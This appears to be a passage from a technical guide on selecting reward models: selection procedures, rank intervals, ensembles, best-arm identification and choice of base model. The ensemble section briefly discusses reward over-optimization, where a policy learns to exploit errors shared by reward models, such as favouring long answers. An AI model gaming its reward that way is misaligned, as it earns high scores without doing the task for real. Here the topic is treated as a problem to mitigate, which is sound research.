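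1. Test each candidate on n₀ items of its own and calculate its average and sample variance S².
2. For each pair i and j, calculate a margin W = t × √((S_i² + S_j²)/n₀), where t is the (1 − α/2)^(1/(k−1)) quantile of Student's t distribution with n₀ − 1 degrees of freedom.
3. Drop every candidate that trails another by more than their margin.
4. If more than one candidate is left, test each survivor up to the number of items that Rinott's procedure requires for an error of α/2.
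5. Pick the survivor with the highest average over both rounds.

The original screen uses W − δ in step 3. It drops more candidates but protects the best one only if that candidate leads by at least δ.

The procedure can fail by dropping the best candidate in the first round or by choosing badly in the second. Each round is allowed a risk of α/2, so the total risk is at most α. Survivors tend to have had good luck in the first round, so if the developer reuses those results, the proof requires Rinott's constant for all ten original candidates, however few survive. If the developer instead discards the first-round results and tests the survivors on fresh items, the constant can be based on the number of survivors, and the overall confidence is (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂). With a risk of 2.5% in each round, that is 95.06%, a negligible gain over 95%.

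Suppose the ten candidates need separate items and the variances are known. After 1,000 items each, a screen with a 2.5% error has a cut-off of 5.2 points and leaves about five candidates. Each survivor then needs about 5,600 fresh items, which brings the total to roughly 39,000 labels, compared with 55,000 for Bechhofer's procedure. Reusing the first 1,000 results would not reduce the total here, because the larger constant raises each survivor's requirement to about 6,800.

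With shared items, the two-stage approach needs about 3,000 labels if the second round uses fresh items, compared with 2,200 for a single round. It saves about a fifth of the runs, so it is better suited to long-reasoning judges than to ordinary reward models.

Splitting α equally between the screen and the selection is a sensible default, but another split may need fewer observations. Zhao and colleagues simulated 100 options with true means of 1 to 100. The total number of observations was lowest when the screen had a smaller share of the error than the selection and no tolerance of its own. A first round of fewer than ten observations per option was enough to drop about 80 options. That figure won't carry over to reward models. In the simulation, the standard deviation of one observation was only about 5.5, while the true means spanned a range of 99. A single right-or-wrong result for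 a reward model varies by far more than the whole spread from A to J.

### Rank intervals and tiers

A leaderboard raises the same problem for every position. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, give each model a range of ranks. They compare it with every other model in one-sided paired tests and count the clear results:

best possible rank = 1 + number of models significantly better

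worst possible rank = k − number of models significantly worse

Each direction gets half of α. Within each direction, Holm's correction tests the smallest of m p-values against (α/2)/m, the next against (α/2)/(m − 1), and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold.

If the measured gaps in the running example equalled the true ones, the possible ranks with 1,000 shared items would be 1 to 3 for A, 1 to 5 for B, 1 to 6 for C, 1 to 7 for D and 2 to 8 for E. A, B, C and D could therefore each be first. Gupta's rule would keep A, B and C but narrowly drop D, because it uses all of α on one question.

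Neuhof and Benjamini applied the method to human votes on 45 chatbots from Arena, the successor to Chatbot Arena, each with more than 2,000 comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro was clearly first. The next seven models had rank intervals that began at 2 or 4 and ended at 7 or 8, so they form a natural tier. The intervals for places 9 to 40 overlapped in an unbroken chain, so any tier boundary among them would separate models that cannot be distinguished from the votes. The intervals matched Arena's published "rank spread" for about half the models and were wider for the others.

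A common shortcut is to resample the items many times and record how each model's rank varies. In simulations by Neuhof and Benjamini, bootstrap intervals built this way contained the true ranks 98% of the time when no models were tied, but only 66% of the time when some were. Their own method reached 98% even with ties. The top models in a pool are usually nearly tied, so the shortcut is least reliable for the models a developer most needs to compare.

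The intervals' 95% guarantee applies to a model chosen before the test, but not to the top-scoring model, because the developer picked that model for its high score.

The intervals also depend on what the evaluator treats as the sample. Neuhof and Benjamini found that models' ranks overlapped when they treated the 57 subjects as the sample, but hardly at all when they treated 100 wordings of the prompt as the sample. All 15 models were indistinguishable in abstract algebra but fell into groups in high-school macroeconomics. More questions in the same subjects would narrow each subject's intervals but would not remove the differences in ranking between subjects. The developer should therefore look at the ranks in each topic before trusting a shortlist based on the average.

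### Best, equal and uncertain

Three statements are easy to confuse when several candidates have similar scores:

- "The best candidate is in this set." Gupta's rule supports this. It does not follow that every survivor is good, because a weak candidate can survive through luck or because the test was small.
- "These candidates are equal." Failing to find a difference does not establish this. The developer has to show that the difference is smaller than δ in both directions. For A and B, with a true gap of 1 point, that takes about 4,100 shared items even if the measured gap comes out exactly right.
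- "These ranks are uncertain." Rank intervals support this. Two models can have overlapping intervals and still differ significantly in a direct comparison, because the intervals correct for many comparisons at once.

Conversely, on a large enough test, every model can have its own rank even when the gaps are too small to matter. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest testing whether a gap exceeds a margin set in advance, such as 2 points, and δ is that margin here.

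### A shortlist that will not shrink

If A, B and C remain after 1,000 items, labelling more items of the same kind will separate them slowly, since even 8,800 items leave 1.5 candidates on average. A more expensive test that is closer to downstream performance may separate them better, especially for reinforcement learning, where differences in accuracy among decent reward models have predicted little about the trained policy. The number of remaining candidates to send to training runs depends on the budget.

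The developer can also choose on other grounds. Goldsman and colleagues mention ease of installation and maintenance cost, and for reward models the obvious ones are running cost, safety and shared lineage with the policy. The test results limit what such a choice can cost in accuracy. With 95% probability, no rival's luck exceeds the best candidate's by more than the cut-off width, and whenever that holds,

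loss from choosing a candidate ≤ its measured gap to the leader + dσ/√n

for all candidates at once. If C measures 2 points behind the leader after 1,000 shared items, choosing it gives up at most 5 points. After 2,200 items the limit is 4 points. A developer who would accept that loss for a model a quarter of the size can stop testing.

The developer should apply any minimum safety score before drawing up the shortlist. Otherwise they could drop a safe candidate for trailing the leader by more than the cut-off, and then find that the leader fails the safety test.

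### Using several reward models together

Instead of choosing, the developer could keep all three survivors and average their scores, after bringing them to a common scale. Such a combination is called an ensemble. It helps to the extent that its members make different mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula for this. If J reward models have equally variable errors with an average correlation of ρ, their average is as precise as that of

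J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In their tests, four models were worth about 1.5. That implies a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 1.8.

The running example is similar. A and B are wrong on 24% and 25% of items and disagree on 15%, so they are both wrong on 17%, and their errors have a correlation of about 0.6. If item difficulty follows a beta distribution, a majority vote of A, B and C is right about 76% of the time, which is 1 point better than the average member and no better than A alone. The vote takes three times as much compute to run, but it gives the developer A's accuracy without having to find out which candidate is A.

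Afrin and Shihab found much the same with real models. They used five reward models to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. The answers came from a very small language model that was right 3% of the time. An ensemble that averaged the five reward models chose a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems and the best single model for 7.5%, a difference that chance could explain. The ensemble beat the average single model by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). At least one of the 32 answers was correct for 36.7% of the problems, so every method failed to choose a correct answer for most of the problems that had one. The clearer benefit was that the ensemble overestimated the quality of its chosen answers less than single models did.

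*BaseReward* (2025), a study of reward models for images and text, reports a more favourable result for averaging on image-and-text benchmarks, where combining two models built on different base models raised accuracy to 82.6%, compared with 81.0% for the better of the two. On text alone, the pair scored 80.7%, slightly below the better model's 81.1%, but adding a third model trained only on text raised accuracy to 82.7%. Weighting the models by validation accuracy did worse than a plain average on both kinds of task. Afrin and Shihab also found no weighting rule that clearly beat the plain average, so a developer has little reason to use labels to tune the weights.

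Building an ensemble can bring back the original selection problem. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes combinations of reward functions, some of them found by automated search, for training on school mathematics. The large combinations reached F1 scores of about 0.79, clearly better than the 0.74 for a combination of three functions. But the best large combination led another large one by only 0.006, less than the variation between random seeds.

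The main argument for ensembles in reinforcement learning is that several reward models are harder for a policy to exploit than one. Besides averaging the scores, a developer can use the lowest score that any member gives an answer, or subtract a penalty when the members disagree. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes both methods and concludes that ensembles reduce exploitation without eliminating it. If every member overrates long answers, the members will agree, and the policy will learn to write long answers. Afrin and Shihab prove that the members' scores alone cannot reveal an error they all share. Detecting it takes outside evidence, such as human labels or a program that checks the answers.

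The other objection is the resources required. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* reports that ten separately stored reward models of only 2 billion parameters each take up about 90 gigabytes. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists designs that use fewer resources, including several output layers on one shared network, small add-on sets of weights (LoRA), and averaging the parameters of several models into one. In one comparison it cites, LoRA ensembles resisted exploitation better than ensembles that differed only in their output layers.

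Reward models that share less of their training are likely to share fewer errors. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles worked better when their members differed in pretraining and not only in preference training. For best-of-N sampling, this favours combining shortlisted reward models built on different base models. For reinforcement learning, it conflicts with the advice to stay within the policy's own lineage. A safer ensemble there would use base models that differ in their pretraining seed but otherwise match the policy's lineage, though few developers have such models.

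## Directing evaluation effort while results come in

When each candidate needs its own test, a developer can save money by dropping candidates that fall behind, as Kim and Nelson's procedure does. Machine-learning researchers study this problem under the name "best-arm identification". The goal is to find the best of several options from noisy results, using the results so far to choose which option to test next. The name comes from the "multi-armed bandit", a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Here an arm is a candidate, and a pull is one evaluation, meaning one run of one candidate on one item.

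*Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (Garivier and Kaufmann, 2016) distinguishes two versions of the problem. With fixed confidence, the developer sets the error probability α and tries to reach it with as few evaluations as possible. With a fixed budget, the developer sets the number of evaluations and tries to minimize the probability of error.

### How hard a pool is

A candidate's gap, Δ, is the distance between its true score and the best one. Ruling out a candidate takes a number of evaluations that grows with 1/Δ², so researchers measure the difficulty of a pool by

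H = sum of 1/Δ² over all candidates

The best candidate has no gap of its own, so the sum uses its lead over the runner-up instead. In the running example, A and B each contribute 10,000, C contributes 2,500, D about 1,100 and J only about 120. The near-tie between A and B accounts for almost four fifths of the total, which is about 25,400. Some writers leave out the best candidate's term, which lowers the total to about 15,400, and call this version H₁.

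Garivier and Kaufmann prove that no procedure can avoid this cost. Their argument compares the real pool with slightly altered pools in which A is not the best, such as one where A and B both score about 75.5% and B is just ahead. A procedure that is right 95% of the time in every pool must collect enough evidence to tell the real pool from each altered one. Each evaluation adds only a little evidence, and the best possible plan divides the evaluations so as to rule out the most plausible alternative as fast as possible. This gives

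average number of evaluations ≥ T* × (1 − 2α) × ln((1 − α)/α)

where T* depends on the gaps. For normally distributed results with variance σ², it lies between 2σ²H and 4σ²H.

For α = 5%, T* is multiplied by 2.65. With separate items for each candidate, T* is about 17,000 in the example, so finding A takes at least 45,000 evaluations on average. Bechhofer's procedure would need 220,000 to guarantee finding a best candidate that leads by 1 point, so far fewer evaluations might be enough. Shared items could lower the minimum to roughly 18,000, because they reduce the effective variance from 0.187 to 0.075.

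A developer who accepts any candidate within δ of the best faces an easier problem. If δ is 2 points, every gap below 2 points counts as 2 points, which reduces H from 25,400 to about 10,400.

### Successive elimination

The simplest fixed-confidence procedure is successive elimination, which Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour (2006), in *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for the Multi-Armed Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, set out for any results between 0 and 1. With k candidates, it works as follows:

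1. Test every surviving candidate on one more item.
2. After t items, calculate w = √(ln(ckt²/α)/t), where c is a constant slightly above 4.
3. Drop every candidate whose measured score is 2w or more behind the leader's.
4. If one candidate is left, pick it. Otherwise go back to step 1.

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how likely an average of bounded results is to stray far from its true value. After t items, the probability that a candidate's measured score is wrong by w or more is at most 2α/(ckt²). The sum of these probabilities over all t is less than α/k, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65. The probability that any of the k candidates ever has such an error is therefore below α. As long as every measured score stays within w of the true one, the best candidate can't fall 2w behind, so it survives. Since w shrinks towards zero, all the others eventually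 drop out.

The procedure therefore picks the best candidate with probability at least 1 − α, however small its lead, unless there is an exact tie. An indifference-zone guarantee holds only if the lead is at least δ, but it lets the developer limit the number of items in advance. Successive elimination can run for a very long time when the top two are close.

The published margin is too wide to be practical for reward models. If every measured gap in the example equalled the true one, J would drop out after about 12,600 items and B after about 1.4 million. The formula allows for the largest possible variance and makes no use of shared items. A developer can improve it by comparing candidates item by item, with a paired variance v of 0.15, and dropping any candidate that trails another by more than

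√(2v × ln((k − 1)t²/α) / t)

This version assumes the average differences are normally distributed, so it should start after a few hundred items. J then drops out after about 675 items and B after about 84,000. Kim and Nelson's procedure dropped both sooner, J after 345 items and B after 1,730, because it isn't designed to distinguish candidates less than δ apart.

Even-Dar and colleagues also describe a version with a tolerance, which stops early once every survivor has been evaluated on enough items for the leader to be within the tolerance of the best, with the required probability. This guarantee on the probability of good selection is known in the bandit literature as an (ε, δ) guarantee, where ε is the tolerance (δ here) and δ is the error probability (α here).

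In the example, the developer could allow a 2.5% chance of dropping the best candidate and a 2.5% chance of a bad final choice, and stop after 2,700 shared items. Candidates F to J would drop out before then, and the whole test would take about 20,700 evaluations, compared with 22,000 for Bechhofer's procedure and about 8,400 for Kim and Nelson's. The bandit version has the firmer proof of good selection but needs almost as many evaluations as Bechhofer's.

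A better theoretical rate may not help either. Even-Dar and colleagues' median elimination drops the worse half of the candidates in each round, and its total number of evaluations grows as (k/δ²) × ln(1/α). This matches the worst-case lower bound up to a constant factor, but the constant is so large that with δ = 2 points and α = 5%, the first round alone takes about 766,000 items per candidate.

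### The cost of looking repeatedly

The t² in these margins allows for checking the results after every item. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value when checked once, at a time planned in advance. A developer who checks it repeatedly and stops the first time it shows a difference has many opportunities to mistake chance for a real difference.

Suppose two candidates are equally good and the developer tests the difference at the usual 5% level each time they look at the results. With ten evenly spaced looks, the chance of at least one falsely significant result is about 19%, and with 100 looks it is about 37%. A developer who never stops testing is certain to get one eventually. Dropping the apparent loser after each evening's results has the same problem, and with ten candidates there are more chances for error.

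One remedy is to fix the number of looks and divide the error among them. Dividing a 5% error rate among five looks gives each 1%, which widens the interval for a single comparison from 1.96 to 2.58 standard errors. Another is to use intervals that hold at every look, as successive elimination does. *lil' UCB* (2013) derives tighter intervals of this kind from the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far a running average strays over an unlimited number of looks. Relative to the standard error, their margin needs to grow only with the square root of ln(ln t), which increases extremely slowly.

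### LUCB and Track-and-Stop

Successive elimination tests all survivors equally, whereas LUCB (short for "lower and upper confidence bound") concentrates on the comparison that is hardest to settle. At each step it tests the candidate with the highest measured score and the rival with the highest upper confidence limit. As *Best-Arm Identification in Correlated Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) explains, LUCB stops when the leader's lower limit is above every other candidate's upper limit. A developer who has set a tolerance can use the stopping rule from Ma and Henderson's procedure instead. In the example, LUCB would soon use most of its evaluations on A and B.

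Garivier and Kaufmann's procedure, Track-and-Stop, is designed to reach the lower bound. The derivation of the bound also gives the ideal share of evaluations for each candidate. In the running example, the shares are 44% for A, 43% for B, 6% for C, 3% for D and 4% for the other six together.

The developer doesn't know the gaps, so Track-and-Stop calculates the shares from the measured scores, tests whichever candidate is furthest below its share, and recalculates. It also gives every candidate a minimum number of tests, because a good candidate with an unlucky start might otherwise never get the tests that would correct its low score. It stops when the results are sufficiently more likely under the current ranking than under any alternative in which another candidate is best.

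As α approaches zero, the average number of evaluations approaches the lower bound in every pool with a unique best candidate. This is the strongest result for fixed confidence, but it is more accurate for very small error probabilities than for the 5% in the example. The theory assumes that the candidates' results are independent, so a developer who tests them on the same items would have to adapt the stopping rule to paired differences.

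### Spending a fixed budget

Suppose the developer can run 20,000 evaluations. An even split gives each of the ten candidates 2,000 items. If the candidates share those items, the difference between A and B has a standard error of 0.87 points, so B outscores A about 12% of the time.

Karnin, Koren and Somekh (2013), in *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*, proposed sequential halving. It divides the budget equally among rounds and drops about half the candidates after each one. Ten candidates need four rounds of 5,000 evaluations:

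1. Test all ten on 500 items each and keep five.
2. Test the five on 1,000 more items each and keep three.
3. Test the three on about 1,670 more items each and keep two.
4. Test the two on 2,500 more items each and pick the better one.

The original procedure ranks candidates only by their results in the current round, so the final decision uses 2,500 items and would rank A and B in the wrong order about 10% of the time. If the developer keeps the earlier results, the final decision uses about 5,670 items and the risk falls to about 3%. The chance of eliminating A before the final is below 1%, because several rivals would have to outscore A at once. If each candidate were scored on separate items, the risk in the final comparison would be about 11%.

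*Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Audibert, Bubeck and Munos, 2010) describes an older procedure, successive rejects, which drops one candidate at a time and keeps all earlier results. When s candidates are left, it drops the worst one after each has been evaluated on about T/(Ls) items. Here T is the budget and L = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k for k starting candidates, or 2.43 for ten.

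*Rethinking Successive Rejects Algorithms* (Khair and Komiyama, 2026) changes only this schedule. It makes the number of items proportional to 2s/(s − 1)², which moves effort from the early rounds to the last ones. The early decisions need fewer items because a good candidate comes last only if all its rivals beat it at once, which is unlikely when there are many.

| Procedure | Items each with ten left | With five left | With three left | With two left | Chance of misordering A and B at the end |
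|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 2,000 | – | – | – | 12% |
| Sequential halving, results kept | 500 | 1,500 | 3,170 | 5,670 | 3% |
| Successive rejects | 820 | 1,650 | 2,740 | 4,110 | 5% |
| Khair and Komiyama's schedule | 390 | 980 | 2,350 | 6,280 | 2% |

Khair and Komiyama tested the new schedule on 12 simulated problems with 31 to 80 options. It made clearly fewer errors than the original on nine of them and clearly more on one, where its error rate was 15.9% instead of 5.0%. On that problem, it gave each option only 27 observations before the first elimination, while the original gave 53. Eliminations are final, so taking too few observations in the first round can cause more errors than the extra observations in later rounds prevent.

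In the example, these procedures pick A more often, but this helps the developer little because they regard B and C as good enough. The even split already picks D or a worse candidate less than 0.1% of the time, and halving raises the winner's average true score by only about 0.1 points. A developer who would accept any of A, B or C would do better to run fewer evaluations than to allocate all 20,000 more cleverly.

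### Error bounds for fixed-budget procedures

For successive rejects with normal results, Khair and Komiyama prove that

P(missing the best candidate) ≤ (k(k − 1)/4) × exp(−(T − k)/(8σ²LH₁))

The error thus falls exponentially as the budget grows, and more slowly in a harder pool. But with 20,000 evaluations on separate items, the right-hand side is above 1, so it gives no useful limit on the error. It falls below 5% only at about 342,000 evaluations.

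For sequential halving, with results between 0 and 1, the corresponding bound is

P(missing the best candidate) ≤ 3 log₂k × exp(−T/(8H₂ log₂k))

H₂ is the largest value of i/Δᵢ² among candidates ranked second or lower, where i is the candidate's true rank. In the example, H₂ is 20,000, and the bound does not fall below 5% until about 2.8 million evaluations. Both formulas are useful for comparing procedures as budgets grow, but a developer should plan a real test with calculations like those in the table or by simulating plausible pools.

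Fixed-budget procedures also give no confidence statement about the winner. Halving returns one even when the last two candidates are tied.

The theory for a fixed budget is less complete than the theory for fixed confidence, where Track-and-Stop is asymptotically optimal in every pool. *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem* (2016) proved that, unless the developer knows the difficulty of the pool fairly closely in advance, any procedure has an error of at least about exp(−T/(H ln k)) in some pool. This ruled out the procedure researchers had expected to find, whose error would always be about exp(−T/H). The extra ln k arises because the procedure has to learn how hard the pool is while using up the budget.

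Degenne (2023), in *On the Existence of a Complexity in Fixed Budget Bandit Identification*, proved that no single procedure reduces the chance of a wrong choice at the best possible rate for every pool of candidates, even with two candidates and right-or-wrong results. A procedure tuned to one kind of pool must therefore fall short of that rate on another.

In the worst case, measured by error rate relative to H₁, Khair and Komiyama's schedule achieves at least 11/12 of the best rate possible for any adaptive procedure with normally distributed results. For the original successive rejects, the fraction approaches one quarter as the pool grows. A fixed schedule is therefore a reasonable default, since more complicated procedures could gain little by that measure.

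### Optimal computing budget allocation

Researchers in computer simulation approached the fixed budget differently. Chun-Hung Chen and three colleagues published optimal computing budget allocation in 2000. It asks how to divide a budget so that an approximate probability of correct selection is as high as possible. For every candidate i other than the best, the answer is

number of items for i ∝ σᵢ²/Δᵢ²

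number of items for the best = σ × √(sum of (number of items for i)²/σᵢ²)

where σ in the second line is the best candidate's standard deviation. Candidates with noisy results or small gaps get more items. If the variances are equal, the example's budget of 20,000 gives about 8,060 items to A, 7,750 to B, 1,940 to C and only 96 to J.

In practice, the developer first tests all candidates on a modest number of items, estimates the gaps and variances, allocates a batch of the budget accordingly, and recalculates. The formula assumes that the estimates are right. If A and B happen to have almost the same measured score, it will assign nearly all the evaluations to them, even if the developer doesn't care which of the two wins. Replacing small estimated gaps with δ prevents this.

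### Top-two Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, introduced in 1933, uses randomness to divide evaluation effort among the candidates. The developer keeps a probability distribution for each candidate's true score. For right-or-wrong results, this can be a beta distribution whose parameters are the number of right answers plus one and the number of wrong answers plus one. At each step, the developer draws one score from each distribution and tests the candidate with the highest draw.

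Giving most of the tests to whichever option seems best so far works well for a website that earns money from each visitor and wants to show its best page as often as possible. It is less suitable for choosing a winner, because once page A seems best, page B gets too few tests to settle the comparison.

Top-two Thompson sampling corrects this. With probability β, the developer tests the candidate with the highest draw. Otherwise, the developer redraws until a different candidate has the highest draw and tests that one. The strongest rivals then get a steady share of the tests. *Asymptotically Optimal Linear Best Feasible Arm Identification with Fixed Budget* (2025) notes that the method reaches the best rate only if β equals the ideal share of tests for the best candidate. That share is 44% in the example, so the common choice of one half would be close.

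### Applications to language models

Zhou, Belardi and colleagues (2024), in *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation*, tested an adaptive method on stored results for language models and prompts. Their starting point was UCB-E, the other procedure in the 2010 paper by Audibert and colleagues. After n items, it calculates

measured score + √(a/n)

for each candidate and tests the one with the highest value. The second term favours candidates with few tests. With a = 1, it adds 10 points after 100 items and 1 point after 10,000. The theoretical guarantee needs a value of a that depends on H₁, which the developer doesn't know, but Zhou and colleagues found that a = 1 worked well on all their data.

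A low-rank method also uses similarities between items to predict missing results. It gives each candidate one number and each item another, and predicts a result as their product. It fits 64 such models to different random parts of the data and treats disagreement among them as uncertainty. The method then picks the most promising candidate and tests it on the item whose predicted result is most uncertain. The first 5% of the evaluations are chosen at random to provide data for the initial predictions.

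Across six sets of results, with 103 to 205 candidates each, the adaptive methods found the best candidate with 5% to 15% of the evaluations in a full test. In one comparison of 153 models, where a full test would have cost almost $800, they found the best model in every trial with 8% of the evaluations, while the non-adaptive methods needed 80% to 90%. Plain UCB-E was slightly better on easy sets, and the low-rank version saved about another 10% of the full budget on hard ones. H₁ ranged from 966 to 107,445, so the running example, at 15,400, would have been moderately difficult.

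These savings are relative to a full test on a finite set of items. The "best" candidate was the one with the highest average on all the stored items, which need not have the highest true score. When 205 prompts are compared on 784 mathematics problems, the full test may well pick the wrong prompt, and an adaptive method that finds the same winner with fewer evaluations repeats the error. Zhou and colleagues partly allowed for this by also accepting a selected candidate if its score was within 0.1 or 1 point of the top score, or not significantly different from it.

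*Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) studies human evaluation, where each test takes an annotator's time. It replays 37 machine translation evaluations from 2023 to 2025, with about 15 models and 570 items each and 290,000 human scores in all. Its simplest method tests every model on five items, then picks a model at random for each later test, with probability proportional to 1/rank. In a pool of ten, the current leader gets about 34% of the later tests, the second 17% and the last 3%.

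They measured success by a rank correlation that gives the most weight to errors near the top, averaged over many budgets. The second column below shows the correlation with all places weighted equally.

| Method | Weighted towards the top | All places equal |
|---|---|---|
| Even split | 0.924 | 0.892 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.922 | 0.880 |
| Sequential halving | 0.937 | 0.834 |
| Upper confidence bound | 0.943 | 0.898 |
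| Successive rejects | 0.949 | 0.878 |
| Sampling by 1/rank | 0.951 | 0.885 |
| Greedy method that knows all results | 0.951 | 0.894 |

Rank-weighted sampling did as well as a method that looked ahead one step with full knowledge of the results. Successive rejects was almost as good, so concentrating on the top models mattered more than the exact rule for doing so. Most adaptive methods ranked the weaker models less accurately than the even split did, but a developer who only wants the best model can accept this. The organisers of WMT 2026, a machine-translation competition, have since used this kind of sampling in their live human evaluation.

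Zouhar and colleagues prove that sampling in proportion to the square root of each place's importance is optimal, but only for a weighted sum of the variances of the scores. That sum doesn't depend on the gaps between scores, so rank-weighted sampling gives the leader a third of the evaluations even when it is 10 points ahead. In the example, if the ranks were right throughout, B would get about 3,400 of the 20,000 evaluations, fewer than under halving, and the chance of misordering A and B would be about 7%.

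They also prove that choosing the best set of evaluations is NP-hard even when every result is known in advance, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist. The proof uses artificial scores that rise and fall as the number of items changes, which make the problem equivalent to packing a knapsack with the most valuable objects. This rules out a perfect plan for arbitrary data, but it doesn't make it hard to find a good candidate when the items are in random order.

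The order of items matters when candidates have different numbers of tests. When the translation items ran from easy to hard, successive rejects fell from 0.949 to 0.749, because models with few tests had been tested only on easy items and looked better than they were. A statistical correction for difficulty raised it to 0.912. The simplest protection is to put the items in one random order and test every candidate in that order. The items for a candidate that stops early are then a subset of those for the candidates that continue, which makes the error in the difference between any two candidates as small as possible.

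*AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report* (2026) describes software that uses successive elimination and a version of LUCB to choose a combination of language models for an AI agent. No published study appears to have used best-arm identification to choose a reward model. The translation results are probably the closest guide, since they involve a similar number of candidates and expensive human judgements.

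### When adaptive testing gains little

Adaptive testing saves runs but can require more labels. With 20,000 evaluations, an even split among ten candidates uses 2,000 shared items, whereas halving uses 5,670 because the last two candidates are scored on items that the others are not. At $5 a label, this raises the cost of labeling from $10,000 to about $28,000. If running the candidates costs almost nothing, a developer who has paid for 5,670 labels should score all ten candidates on all of them.

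Labelling only the disagreements narrows the difference. The last two candidates disagree on 15% of their items, and the whole halving procedure needs about 1,250 labels, compared with 800 for the even split. The extra $2,250 is worth spending only if the better chance of picking A matters, or if the developer would otherwise have to pay for many more runs to get that better chance.

Near-ties also limit the savings. The top ten scores in Frick and colleagues' human-preference test spanned 3.3 points. If ten candidates' scores were spread evenly over that range, H would be about 189,000 instead of 25,400. Most candidates would stay in contention for a long time, so an adaptive procedure would split much of its budget almost evenly among them. Accepting any candidate within a set tolerance of the best helps more here than a better allocation rule.

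The remaining limit is how often the developer can react to results. A computing cluster or a team of annotators works through items in large batches, and results can't influence a batch that has already started. Zhou and colleagues found that choosing 128 evaluations at a time did clearly worse than choosing 32. In *Efficient Pure Exploration in Adaptive Round model*, Jin, Shi and colleagues design procedures that limit both the number of rounds and the number of evaluations.

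Sequential halving suits this situation well because ten candidates need only four rounds, and all the tests within a round can run in parallel. Successive rejects needs nine rounds, and LUCB may need thousands. With human annotators, the developer should include some answers from weaker candidates in later rounds. Zouhar and colleagues warn that annotators who see only good answers may become stricter, which would make scores from different rounds hard to compare.

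## Choosing the base model and dividing the budget between stages

The procedures so far assume that the candidates already exist, so each additional observation requires one more item. To get any observations for a base model, the developer must first train a reward model on it. Training an 8-billion-parameter reward model took Malik and colleagues 64 GPU-hours, and *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* reports 51 hours on four GPUs, or 204 GPU-hours, for a single reward model.

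The result is also noisier than the score of a finished reward model, because it depends on the random seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, repeated the same training run with different seeds and found that the variance between runs was about twice the sampling variance. In the running example, a seed effect of 0.7 points is larger than the sampling error from the items once the developer has about 1,500 shared items. Beyond that, a second training run improves the comparison more than additional labels do.

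Tuning adds another source of error. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B SFT with the same preference data and learning rate. The Qwen model led by 3.4 points on RewardBench 2 after one epoch (63.4 to 60.0) but by only 0.2 after two (63.7 to 63.5). A developer who tried only one setting could have concluded that the base model mattered a lot or hardly at all, depending on the number of epochs.

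### Forty base models, two training methods

In December 2024, more than half of the top 30 reward models on RewardBench were built on Llama 3 models. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, by Kian Ahrabian and four co-authors, tests whether Llama 3 is a good default. They trained reward models from 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters and scored them on RewardBench.

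They trained reward models with the standard Bradley-Terry method, using one epoch on a small set of human preferences, and with regression. In regression, the reward model is trained to predict people's ratings of each answer on attributes such as correctness and verbosity, and the score is a weighted sum of these predictions. They tried ten learning rates per base model for each method, and the whole project took about 4,500 GPU-hours.

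| Size of base model | Llama default | Best alternative, regression | Best alternative, Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 billion | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B, +10.8 points | Gemma 2 2B, +14.3 points |
| 3 to 6 billion | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 3B, +3.1 points | Qwen2.5 3B, +13.6 points |
| 6 billion or more | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B, +4.9 points | Qwen2.5 7B, +7.4 points |

The paper's headline gain of "up to 14%" is the 14.3 points in the top row, where the best model has twice as many parameters as the Llama model. At the sizes most developers would use, the gain is 5 to 7 points.

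The ranking of base models also depends heavily on the training method. Across the 40 models, the published scores with regression and with Bradley-Terry have a correlation of only about 0.4. Falcon3 10B, for example, comes third with regression but ties for 33rd with Bradley-Terry. Ahrabian and colleagues report that the Bradley-Terry runs were unstable and prone to overfitting. Many of those reward models scored below 60%, when guessing would score 50%.

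The training recipe can matter more than the base model. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 68.7 in the Bradley-Terry runs of Ahrabian and colleagues. Malik and colleagues trained three reward models from the same base model with the same loss but far more preference data, and these scored between 88.6 and 89.3 on the same benchmark. A developer should therefore compare base models using the recipe and data planned for the final reward model, because a ranking from someone else's recipe may not carry over.

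### Predicting the score from published benchmarks

Training 40 reward models to choose one is too expensive for most developers, so Ahrabian and colleagues looked for a cheaper method. They compared the reward models' scores with their base models' results on more than 30 common benchmarks. Several benchmarks had a correlation of 0.8 or more with the reward-model score. ANLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, had the highest correlation.

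Such a correlation is less useful than it sounds, because much of it comes from the weak models at the bottom. The developer cares about the top few, so the team also measured overlap, the share of the top k models on a benchmark that are also among the top k as reward models. They set a minimum of 40% for the top five, which means finding two of the best five base models, and 70% for the top ten. Only a few benchmarks reached this minimum.

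They then used an elastic net to combine benchmarks. This is a form of regression that sets the weights of unhelpful inputs to zero. Five inputs remained: two coding tests (MBPP+ and HumanEval+), a test of toxic language (ToxiGen), a test of instruction following (IFEval) and the number of parameters. The overlap, averaged over the top five to top ten, was 18% higher than with the best single benchmark. If the 18% means percentage points, as the 14% does, the combination finds about one more of the best five models.

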